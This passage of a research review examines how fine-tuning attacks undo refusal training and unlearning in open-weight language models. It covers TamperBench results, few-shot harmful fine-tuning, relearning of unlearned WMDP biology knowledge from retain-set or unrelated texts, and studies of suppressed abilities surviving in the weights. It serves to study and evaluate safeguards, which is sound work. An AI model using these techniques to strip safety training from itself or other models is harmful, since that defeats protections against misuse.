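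Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be more helpful may work against training it to be harmless. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, which suggests that part of the effect comes from the size and instability of the updates. The weak model's demonstrations in the password-lock experiments had a similar but smaller effect. Safety weakened more in some of the eleven categories than in others, and this pattern recurred in both models and with every harmless data set.

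Xie, Song and Luo (2025) tested ten models in *Attack via Overfitting* and found that fine-tuning on only ten harmless question-answer pairs can be enough to make a model comply with harmful requests.

### TamperBench and its harmfulness score

The models of 2023 are now several generations old, and each study used its own tests and training settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied the same nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral models. Six of the attacks fine-tune a model on harmful examples, and two fine-tune it on harmless text. The ninth alters the numerical representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

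An attack can fail because the attacker chose a poor learning rate. To reduce this risk, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model, varying the learning rate, the number of steps (from 16 to 1,024), the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. They reported the most harmful result among the trials that preserved the model's general ability. They did not search settings for the ninth attack, which took seven to eight times as much computation per run, so its weaker results are less conclusive.

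The harmfulness score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1. A judge model reads each answer and decides whether it is a refusal. It also rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score of an answer is

(1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, a compliant answer rated 3 on both scales scores 0.5, and one rated 5 on both scores 1. The score of a model is the average over all the test requests. This is more informative than counting refusals, because a vague or incoherent answer earns little.

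All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on them, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had modified to resist attacks. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack on 14 of the models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful examples with a jailbreak prompt. Its average score was 0.84, slightly higher than ordinary full fine-tuning (0.82) and LoRA (0.81).

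A high score does not always mean that an attack undid refusal training. Some of the 21 models were base models, which have had only pretraining, and Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any attack. Reporting the best of several runs also inflates the scores somewhat, as in the password-lock experiments.

Each of these fine-tuning runs used 1,350 examples, too many to count as few-shot, but Hossain and colleagues also tried using fewer. With 64 harmful examples and 30 trials, LoRA brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, so larger models were no safer. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, going from 64 harmful examples to 3,000 raised the best scores only from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Scores in that test were lower overall, so the difference between them is more informative than their level. The small gain suggests that the first few dozen examples account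 for most of the attack's effect.

### The limit on lost ability

Hossain and colleagues discarded any trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. The 10% is relative to the model's starting accuracy, so a model that starts at 59% must still score at least 53%.

Without this limit, a search for the highest harmfulness score can select broken models. When Hossain and colleagues removed it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Guessing gives about 10%, because each question has ten options. A model in that state may still write fluent, detailed answers to harmful requests and receive high harmfulness ratings, but it would be of little help to anyone. Most of the 2023 studies checked general ability after the attack but did not use it to decide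 which runs to count.

The limit's usefulness depends on how well MMLU-Pro accuracy reflects other abilities. When a model's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10%, its performance on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and instruction following also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. Changes on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, did not correlate with changes on MMLU-Pro. A model could therefore satisfy the limit but still lose skills that matter for misuse in biology.

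### Opposite effects in Llama-3 and Qwen3

If post-training, which is all the training after pretraining and includes refusal training, built in lasting resistance, post-trained models should be less harmful after an attack than their base versions. The Qwen3 models fit this expectation. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 and its base version 0.84, and the other three sizes differed in the same direction. The Llama-3 models contradict it, since the instruction-tuned versions scored higher than their base versions, clearly at 1 billion weights but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

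The components of the score explain much of the contrast. After the attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B refused 15% of the time and the base version 9%. The post-trained model's compliant answers were also slightly less specific (4.60 against 4.76) and less convincing (4.51 against 4.65). Putting these averages into the formula reproduces both scores, and the extra refusals account for roughly three-fifths of the gap. At 8 billion weights, the refusal rates were almost equal, at 11% and 10%, and the difference came mainly from answer quality.

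After the attacks, the two 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models both refused 10% of the time, but the instruction-tuned one gave slightly better answers. At 1 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned model refused less often than the base model, 12% against 20%. Hossain and colleagues think instruction tuning had taught these models to answer questions well and that this skill survived the attack. A base model tends to continue a request as if it were the start of a document. The 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model, before any attack, did this in nine of ten replies in a small sample that the researchers read by hand.

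It is unclear why post-training had the opposite effect in Qwen3, partly because its developer has not published the details of its safety training. Two model families are too few to show whether post-training generally makes models more or less resistant. The results do show that a lower score after an attack does not necessarily mean that the model kept refusing. In another example, the Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion weights scored 0.76 and the one with 8 billion scored 0.84. They refused at nearly the same rate, but the smaller model was worse at answering.

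### Willingness and knowledge

Refusal training changes a model's willingness to answer, meaning only the probability that it complies. Bhardwaj and Poria similarly distinguish a model's behaviour from the facts and concepts it acquired before safety training. They argue that safety training should leave most of that knowledge unchanged, because its harmful and harmless uses overlap. For example, explaining how aspirin is made requires some of the same chemistry as explaining how an illegal drug is made. Developers who train a model to refuse are usually trying to keep that chemistry in the model.

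The success of these attacks therefore shows that refusal was a fragile behaviour. It is weak evidence about whether training can remove knowledge, because refusal training was not meant to remove any. Citing these results as proof that unlearning must fail assumes that unlearning also changes only behaviour, which is the point in dispute. The results do undermine any safety case that relies on refusals alone when outsiders can fine-tune the model.

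These results also support the narrower claim that most of what the attacked models wrote was already available to them before fine-tuning. Ten examples cannot contain the answers to 330 requests in eleven categories. The models of Yang and colleagues answered questions in categories missing from the training data, and models fine-tuned on benign data gave harmful answers that the data did not contain. The evidence is weaker for attacks that used more examples. A model trained on 1,350 or 1,960 harmful answers might have learned some of their content as well as learning to comply. The password-locked models of 2024 were built to settle this doubt.

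Bhardwaj and Poria provide an indirect check on whether their examples taught the models anything besides compliance. They asked each model 101 questions that invite a biased opinion about politics, race, gender or religion, none of which resembled a request for harmful instructions. Biased answers rose from 11 to 75 in Llama-2-Chat 7B, from 10 to 65 in the 13B version and from 12 to 57 in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Four models from the Vicuna family, which had learned by imitating ChatGPT's answers, started at between 45 and 72, and the same training changed their counts by between −11 and +14. If the examples had mainly taught the models to be biased, the Vicuna models should have become consistently more biased as well. The pattern fits better with the attack removing a reluctance, instilled by safety training, to give opinions. However, the Vicuna models also had less room to rise because they started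 much higher.

### Whether more compliant answers are more capable

A refusal scores zero on a test of dangerous capability, so a model that stops refusing can score much higher without having become any better at the task. A higher score after an attack therefore doesn't show whether the attack also improved the model's answers. A developer who wants to measure what a model can do has to test a version that doesn't refuse.

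Fine-tuning mostly made no difference to scores on tests of general ability. Zhan and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, still far above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 69.0%. The largest drop on their five tests was 3 points, on a test of common sense. Lermen and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 62% on MMLU before fine-tuning and 63% after. Yang and colleagues tested eight models, whose average scores over six tests changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points.

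Yang and colleagues noticed larger gains in some models on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test. The larger Baichuan 2 model, for instance, rose from 41.3% to 49.6%. They suggest that safety training had restricted these models' reasoning ability and that the attack restored it. But Falcon-7B fell from 27.2% to 20.8% on the same test, and both Llama models fell slightly, so the gains could as easily come from how fine-tuning changed the form of the answers.

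The results of Hossain and colleagues also suggest that making a model comply does not make it capable. Across 48 model-attack pairs, larger gains in harmfulness tended to come with larger losses on MMLU-Pro, although the correlation was modest (−0.39). When a weak model complied, its answers were still less specific and less convincing than a strong model's. The underlying model seems to determine the quality of the answers, and the attack at best leaves that quality unchanged.

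Most of these measures do not show whether a harmful answer is correct. A judge model that rates specificity and convincingness may give high marks to detailed instructions that would not work. Zhan and colleagues had a person judge whether each reply was useful, but for only 59 requests. None of the six studies with harmful examples measured whether people given the attacked model's answers could accomplish more than people without them.

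## Attacks on models that were made to unlearn

Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge from a model, whereas refusal training deliberately leaves it in place. A fine-tuning attack can test whether the knowledge is really gone. If the model recovers it, that is stronger evidence that it was never removed when the attacker's examples contain little of it. Researchers have fine-tuned unlearned models on the material they were meant to forget, on other text about the same subject, and on unrelated text.

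### How the main unlearning methods work

Gradient difference runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, which makes that text less probable, and trains normally on the retain set. Its loss is

−L_forget + α L_retain

where each L is the usual prediction loss on that set and α sets how strongly the method protects other knowledge. With α at zero, the method is called gradient ascent. Nothing limits how high L_forget can go, so training for too long can ruin the model.

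Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts a technique that trains a model to prefer one answer to another. It uses only the answers to avoid, taken from the forget set, and trains the model to give them a lower probability than the original model did. The updates shrink as that probability falls, which makes NPO more stable than gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), developed by Li and colleagues, uses two losses to train a model so that hazardous text produces activations close to random noise at a chosen layer. The later layers then receive noise whenever a question touches on the hazardous subject.

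### Retraining on the forgotten books

An early target was a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat from *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich. They fine-tuned it on text in which generic content replaced everything specific to the Harry Potter novels. They thought adversarial probing would be the best test, and released the model so that others could probe it.

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned model. They used Eldan and Russinovich's Familiarity measure, in which GPT-4 judges how well a model continues passages about Harry Potter. The unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% below the original. Lynch and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three books, with 800 sentences in one run and 8,000 in another (about 1% and 10% of the series). After 8,000 sentences,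 the unlearned model scored close to the original model before fine-tuning, but still below the original model after the same fine-tuning.

This result is weak evidence that the old knowledge came back. The excerpts directly answer some of the test prompts, such as one about who Harry's friends are, so the attack may have taught the model those answers. Eight thousand sentences is also a lot for a few-shot attack.

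The unlearned model may have had little lost knowledge to recover. When Lynch and colleagues asked it trivia questions, it did slightly better than the original on short answers and almost as well on questions with two options. A model scores higher on Familiarity when it uses the vocabulary of the novels, which the unlearning method trained it to avoid, so the low score mostly showed that the model had stopped using that vocabulary.

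### Related text without the answers

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the answers out of the attacker's data. One of their experiments used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They started with Phi-1.5, a small model already fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs, and used gradient ascent to make it unlearn ten of the authors. The attacker then trained it with LoRA on material that mentioned only one book by each of the ten, and asked it for the titles of their other books.

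After 30 steps of this training, in batches of 8, the model named a missing title in 40% of cases. A copy of Phi-1.5 that had never seen the other titles named none of them after the same training, so the examples did not supply the answers. By 60 steps the success rate had dropped to 20%, as the model began to produce variations on the titles it was training on.

Their other experiments used text that anyone could find or generate. For hazardous knowledge, they picked 15 questions from WMDP, had GPT-4 write at least 800 words of general background for each, and filtered out any text that revealed an answer. They trained the unlearned models on the remaining text for one or two epochs. They then tested the models on 70 WMDP questions with the answer options removed, and a judge model rated the written answers from 1 to 10.

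For copyrighted text, Llama-2-7B-Chat was first trained to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then made to unlearn it. The attacker's data were generic facts about three characters and included nothing from the excerpt. The model was given the first halves of 15 passages to complete, and its completions were scored by their overlap with the real text, where 1 is a perfect match. Two of the unlearning methods in the table, KL minimisation and SCRUB, penalise changes to the model's output probabilities on the retain set.

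| Unlearning method | WMDP answers, unlearned (1–10) | WMDP answers, attacked | Memorised passages, unlearned (0–1) | Memorised passages, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 | 6.13 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| KL minimisation | 2.19 | 6.14 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 | 5.87 | 0.03 | 0.44 |

Before unlearning, the models scored 5.92 on the WMDP answers, which came from Zephyr-7B, and 0.84 on the passages. Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern, scoring 3.69 before unlearning, between 1.00 and 2.61 after unlearning, and between 3.03 and 4.00 after the attack.

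The reproduced passages are more convincing than the rise in ratings on WMDP. The judge rates how good and relevant an answer is, and an unlearned model that writes broken sentences gets a rating near 1. Some of the rise could therefore come from the model becoming fluent again, whether or not its answers were right. Neither fluency nor a list of facts about the characters can explain how a model reproduces the second half of a particular paragraph. But 15 passages from one excerpt is a small sample.

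Hu and colleagues think that these unlearning methods lower the probability of each token in the forget set without breaking the associations between tokens, so training that makes one part of a forgotten text more probable can also bring back the rest. They tested this in a toy case, using lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared between one and seven times. They trained a model to memorise the lists, then made it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. The attacker then trained it on the lists only up to "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model completed the pair every time if the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, 23% of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once.

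### Ten texts from the retain set

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used data even less related to the lost knowledge. They used LoRA to attack three versions of Zephyr-7B: one unlearned with RMU, one unlearned with NPO, and one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to refuse questions about the same hazardous subjects. They trained on as few as five texts from the forget set or ten from the retain set. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

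| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio before the attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After 5 forget-set texts | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After 10 retain-set texts | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Recovered share, 10 retain-set texts | 92% | 66% | 80% |

The ten retain-set texts changed accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by less than two points, so the attack did not work by restoring lost general knowledge. With 1,000 retain-set texts, all three models recovered fully.

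Łucki and colleagues conclude that these unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, much as refusal training does. If RMU and NPO had removed the knowledge, both models should have been much harder to restore than the one trained only to refuse. Instead, RMU was easier to undo than refusal training, and NPO was harder only until the attacker used more data. They also restored the RMU model to 64.7% without any training, by removing from its activations the direction in which they differed from the original model's at each layer. The RMU model therefore did not need to learn anything from the biology texts to recover.

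The description of the ten texts as unrelated to the hazardous knowledge slightly overstates the difference. The retain set for biology consists of harmless papers on general biology. It has no documents in common with the forget set, but it shares the same subject, vocabulary and academic style.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, also tested encyclopaedia articles. Their unlearning method, K-FADE, takes a few large steps that raise the loss on the forget set, each in the direction that least changes the model's outputs on the retain set. On Zephyr-7B, K-FADE lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 64.3% to 30.1%. RMU lowered it to 30.4%, and ELM, which steers the model towards harmless text on the forbidden subject, lowered it to 29.8%.

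The attack trained all the weights for 200 steps in batches of 8, or 1,600 texts counting repeats. Training on Wikipedia articles restored the RMU and ELM models to the original model's score. K-FADE was the most resistant to training on Wikipedia but failed against training on biology papers from either the retain set or the forget set. McKinney and colleagues state that none of the methods they tested, including their own, was robust to fine-tuning. Che and colleagues likewise found eight removal methods vulnerable to varying degrees.

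They did find a cheap way to restore the unlearning afterwards. The developer keeps the difference between the unlearned weights and the original ones, and adds it to the attacked model:

attacked weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

Adding the unlearning update back to the model lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy again, even when the attacker had trained on the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's update than with those of the other two methods. This defense only helps a company that keeps control of the weights, such as one that sells fine-tuning as a service, because someone who has downloaded the model has no reason to add the update back.

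*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys unlearning research up to mid-2026, focusing on methods that train the model further. It distinguishes suppressing a behaviour, weakening the internal representations behind it, and true forgetting, which would make the model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. None of the methods it reviews achieves true forgetting. That standard is very strict, though, and a model could fail to meet it even if no attack that someone could afford to run would recover the knowledge.

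### Splitting the facts in two

In the attacks on WMDP, the argument that fine-tuning did not teach the model the answers is that the attacker's texts seem too few or too remote to contain them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, instead use independent facts, meaning that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the others. For example, the years in which two unconnected events took place are independent. The developer has the model unlearn all the facts, and a random split then divides them into T, which the attacker may train on, and V, which is only for testing. If accuracy on V rises after training on T, T cannot have taught the model those answers.

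Training on T could still restore V if unlearning had given the model a general tendency not to state facts of that kind, because undoing that tendency on T would also undo it on V.

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B with three sets of facts from pretraining. One paired 20th-century events with their years. Another came from MMLU, divided so that T and V covered different academic subjects. The third was WMDP with overlapping questions removed, which cut its 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity to 785. In each set, T had 628 facts and V had 157. The model was made to unlearn the facts, written as plain sentences, by gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers. The attacker then fine-tuned the model on T, written as multiple-choice questions, for up to six epochs.

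They report a recovery rate:

accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method, provided that unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning did not help much. With RMU on the historical dates, accuracy on V stayed high after the attack even when Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. RMU therefore failed to remove the dates even when it did not have to preserve other knowledge.

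The recovery rate makes the attack look more effective than the recovered share does, because it includes what the model could still answer after unlearning. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned model 30%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6% after the attack. The recovered share would then be 31.6 / 40, or 79%, which is still most of what was lost.

Deeb and Roger also tried six learning rates and reported the best epoch as measured on V itself, which pushes the result up. As a control, they invented random birth years for random names and used T to train a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on V was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing, which suggests that this selection adds about six points, far too few to explain the recoveries. However, real exam questions may contain hints that random birth years lack, so the control is weaker evidence for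 WMDP and MMLU.

### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

The birthdays were also a fourth set of facts to unlearn, and the attack often failed to recover them. Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the model on the birthdays, because they could not have been in its pretraining data, and then had it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. Guessing alone would get a quarter of the questions right, so these two methods seem to have removed nearly all knowledge of the birthdays.

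Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which later training can reverse. Unlearning a fact soon after fine-tuning has added it may just undo a recent edit, which isn't possible for a fact learned in pretraining.

Another of their experiments supports the view that the birthdays were really gone. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and applied unlearning only to the second half. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35%, though the knowledge must still have been in the frozen layers, and training on T quickly raised it to 83%. So the attack does recover birthdays when they are still in the weights. It could still miss facts that a model hides separately, because uncovering some would not uncover the rest.

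The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of fact comes from a single data set, and the result depended on its details. The attack succeeded on an earlier version that contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays. Hu and colleagues' memorised passages also came from fine-tuning, and an attack recovered them after they had been unlearned with gradient ascent. But the novels may already have been in Llama-2's pretraining data, and the sentences of a novel are connected to each other, unlike random birthdays.

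If the difference is real, it affects how to interpret much of the unlearning research. TOFU and similar benchmarks teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning and then have it forget them. Deeb and Roger warn that such tests can make a method look more robust than it would be on hazardous knowledge, which models acquire in pretraining.

### Whether the subject or the wording matters

Surprisingly, training on harmless text can restore knowledge that a model was made to unlearn. The usual explanation has been that the text is about a subject related to that knowledge. The BLUR benchmark seemed to confirm this. It sorted training texts into three levels of relevance to the unlearned material, and the more relevant texts restored more of it.

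*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in that comparison. BLUR trained for one epoch on each set of texts, but the sets differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the run stopped. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best score from each run, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

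They propose that the form of the sentences matters more than the subject, and tested this on TOFU. A Llama-2 model unlearned ten invented authors, and the goal was to make it give their full names again. One training set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same words as the test, but about different authors. To compare the wording of two texts, Yoon and colleagues used

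similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

The same-author questions had an average similarity of 0.23 to the test questions, and the same-wording questions 0.45.

Training on the same-wording questions restored more names than training on the same-author questions for every unlearning method, even though only the same-author questions contain the names the model was supposed to recover. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-author questions restored nothing, while the same-wording questions brought names back within a few steps of training.

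The names appear to have come back because unlearning had mainly suppressed the model's ability to begin the answer. TOFU's answers about names nearly all begin with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is". Yoon and colleagues measured the model's loss separately on the stock phrases and on the names, and found that unlearning raised it more on the phrases. Training on the same phrase for other authors restored the beginning, and the model then produced the name. When they paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the loss rose about equally on both parts, and after 50 steps of unlearning, training on questions with the same wording no longer brought the names back.

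When that last experiment changed the supposed cause, the effect disappeared, which is better evidence than a correlation. It is less clear how far the explanation applies beyond TOFU, where the questions follow unusually rigid templates. On BLUR's three benchmarks, all the training texts had similarities between 0.18 and 0.23 to the test material, so variation in wording can explain little there. Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded 100% of the time after training on text ending in "Anthony", 20% after training on lists of women's names, and 9% after training on gibberish. This does not settle the question either, because a list of women's names resembles the forgotten list in both subject and form.

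### Whether the gain is knowledge or answer format

Most of these recoveries were measured with multiple-choice tests. Unlearning could disrupt how the model chooses a letter without removing the knowledge behind the answer, and further training could repair that choice. Further training might also make the model better at picking letters without enabling it to use the facts in any other way. In a case that fits this second possibility, Hu and colleagues could easily retrain an RMU model to answer multiple-choice questions but could not get it to complete sentences about the same material.

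Knowing the format alone cannot produce the right answers. A model that knows the format but no biology should score around 25%, and fine-tuning on ten biology papers raised the RMU model's score to 61.6%. Those papers contained no multiple-choice questions, and neither did the Wikipedia articles used by McKinney and colleagues. Deeb and Roger's attack did train the model on the format, but the same training barely raised the score of a model that had never seen the birthdays. If unlearning only disrupted how the model chose letters, then the model had the knowledge all along, and its low score after unlearning was misleading, not its higher score after the attack.

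In 2026 an independent researcher fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. All six had been trained to forget the material behind WMDP-Bio, and the original model received the same fine-tuning as a control. The RMU version's accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original's 73.2%, while its MMLU accuracy fell by 3.3 points. Mathematics problems are even further from biology than encyclopaedia articles are, so this is strong evidence that the fine-tuning uncovered knowledge the model already had.

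The other five versions recovered less, and some of their gains are weak evidence of recovered knowledge. A version unlearned by gradient difference gained 27.7 points on WMDP-Bio, but it also gained 29.8 on MMLU, so the fine-tuning probably repaired general damage to the model. An NPO version gained 22.5 points because it assigned better probabilities to the answer letters, but it wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so nobody could have learned any biology from its answers.

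The same researcher also read the explanations the models had to give for their choices. Most of these came from models whose accuracy had risen through a change to their activations, but a smaller check after fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. When the RMU version newly got a question right, its explanation supported the answer in 40% of cases. For questions it had answered correctly all along, the figure was 63%, so much of the confusion came from the unlearned model rather than the attack. The samples were small, but they suggest that a recovered answer letter reflects usable knowledge about two-thirds as often as one the model never lost.

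## Evidence that the capability was still in the weights

A higher score after an attack shows that the model now has an ability, but the attack may have taught it that ability. Deeb and Roger reduced this doubt by testing models on different facts from the ones they trained them on. Other researchers have looked for more direct evidence that an ability survived suppression by examining the insides of small networks, comparing unlearned models with models that never saw the forgotten data, and measuring how much information fine-tuning has to supply.

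### A thin wrapper over an intact ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied what fine-tuning does to an ability that a model acquired in pretraining. Fine-tuning might delete the ability, make the model rely on a different one, or leave the ability intact and add a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. Telling these apart requires knowing what computation the model should be doing, so they used small transformers with simple tasks. They built some of these models with Tracr, a tool that turns a program into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings generated by a formal grammar.

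In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often a particular letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples in pretraining involved counting a's and 0.1% involved counting b's. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps to count only b's. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one, in which case the added step would be the wrapper.

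The models appeared to use this shortcut, since they counted b's well only in strings where the b's still outnumbered the a's by one. Their accuracy at counting a's also fell quickly, so an evaluator looking only at their answers would have concluded that they had lost the ability to count a's.

Jain and colleagues checked this with linear probes, which are single layers trained to read some quantity from a network's activations while the network stays frozen. They trained a probe on the output of each transformer block to predict the number of a's. In most cases the probes did about as well on the fine-tuned model as on the pretrained one, so most of the models were still counting the a's internally. Probe accuracy dropped only when b's had been rare in pretraining and the researchers had used the higher of two learning rates for fine-tuning.

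A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model could still use it. The researchers' pruning test is better evidence that it could. They searched for the neurons (units that each compute one number) whose removal would most improve the fine-tuned model's counting of a's. After they removed 5 to 15 neurons from models fine-tuned at the lower learning rate, the models counted a's well again and got worse at counting b's. Removing so few neurons could hardly have created a procedure for counting a's, so the procedure must have survived the fine-tuning.

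They also trained the fine-tuned models to count a's again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. This resembles a few-shot fine-tuning attack, except that it used more than a few examples. For comparison, they took a model pretrained to count b's and trained it to count a's. The comparison model needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the higher learning rate. The models that had once counted a's needed 100 to 1,000 steps if b's were common in their pretraining data, and about 3,000 if b's were very rare.

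The paper's abstract describes this revival as taking "only a few gradient steps", which is hard to reconcile with 3,000 steps. The advantage over the comparison model was also smallest for the models with the clearest wrappers. The comparison was demanding, because a model that can count b's already has most of what it needs to count a's. Still, the speed of recovery alone would have been weak evidence here, and the pruning result makes the wrapper account persuasive.

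### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues also tried to remove an ability deliberately, rather than as a side effect, as when learning to count b's makes a model worse at counting a's. They used language models trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. The models had learned to include a twist when the instructions asked for one, and the researchers used three fine-tuning procedures to stop them. Probes showed that fine-tuning at the lower of two learning rates removed little of the models' internal information about twists, while the higher rate removed somewhat more.

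The researchers then trained the suppressed models to write twists again, and gave the same training to a control model whose pretraining data had contained none. Before this training, the model from the most thorough suppression procedure included twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as the control. After 30 steps at the higher learning rate, the share was 56% for the suppressed model and 31% for the control. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and after 3,000 steps they were 75% and 81%. The suppressed model's faster early gains suggest that it had retained some of the ability. But the control had caught up by the end, so the final scores alone couldn't have shown which model had seen twists in pretraining.

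These percentages are imprecise. Almost all the figures Jain and colleagues report for twists are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. But their loss measurements support the same conclusion. The suppressed models' loss fell sharply within 30 to 300 steps, and the control models' loss never fell to the same level.

The RMU model whose capability Łucki and colleagues restored without any training also fits the wrapper account. But Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, and the higher of these rates sometimes changed more than a wrapper. In the compiled models, for example, it changed which letters the network attended to when no shortcut was available. Their results therefore apply best to fine-tuning at low learning rates, and don't show that every kind of training leaves the original ability in place.

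### Removed neurons and a concept that came back

An ability can also return after researchers have removed part of the network that produced it. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently the neurons responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the original task.

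The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real names it finds. A perfect score is 1. As a control, Lo and colleagues removed the same number of neurons at random from DistilGPT2.

| | DistilBERT, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
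| After removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability and regained nearly all of it in two epochs of retraining. Before the removal, the last layer had the largest share of the neurons that responded most to place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4 had the largest share, up from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, the concept spread more evenly over the layers.

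Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before. One neuron in DistilBERT had responded most strongly to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, the words it responded to most strongly included "Palestinian" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept, but they caution that the relationship is loose.

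This complicates the wrapper account. If an ability can move to other neurons, its quick return doesn't prove that the original mechanism was intact. It also becomes harder to say whether the training elicited the ability or taught it. A neuron that already responds to "Egyptian" needs to change less to respond to "Damascus" than an unrelated neuron would, but it still has to change, so this kind of training builds a new mechanism from neurons that already had related functions.

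However, the experiment is weak evidence that anything survived the removal. Retraining used the task's own training data, which has about 15,000 sentences and more than 7,000 labelled place names, so the models could learn a lot in two epochs. They had originally learned the task in three epochs of the same training, so DistilBERT relearned it in not much less time than it first needed.

In DistilGPT2, removing the neurons ranked as most important for place names lowered the model's score by only 0.05, while removing random neurons lowered it by 0.22. The ranking may have picked out neurons that respond to place names but that the model hardly needs for the task. If so, much of the capability that appeared to recover in DistilGPT2 had never been lost.

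### A comparison with models that never saw the data

Most studies that attack unlearned models lack a control model that never learned the forgotten material. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, could include one because they used image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. Fine-tuning an unlearned classifier on the retain set alone raised its accuracy on the forget set from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the accuracy of the classifier retrained without the forget set stayed at about 50%.

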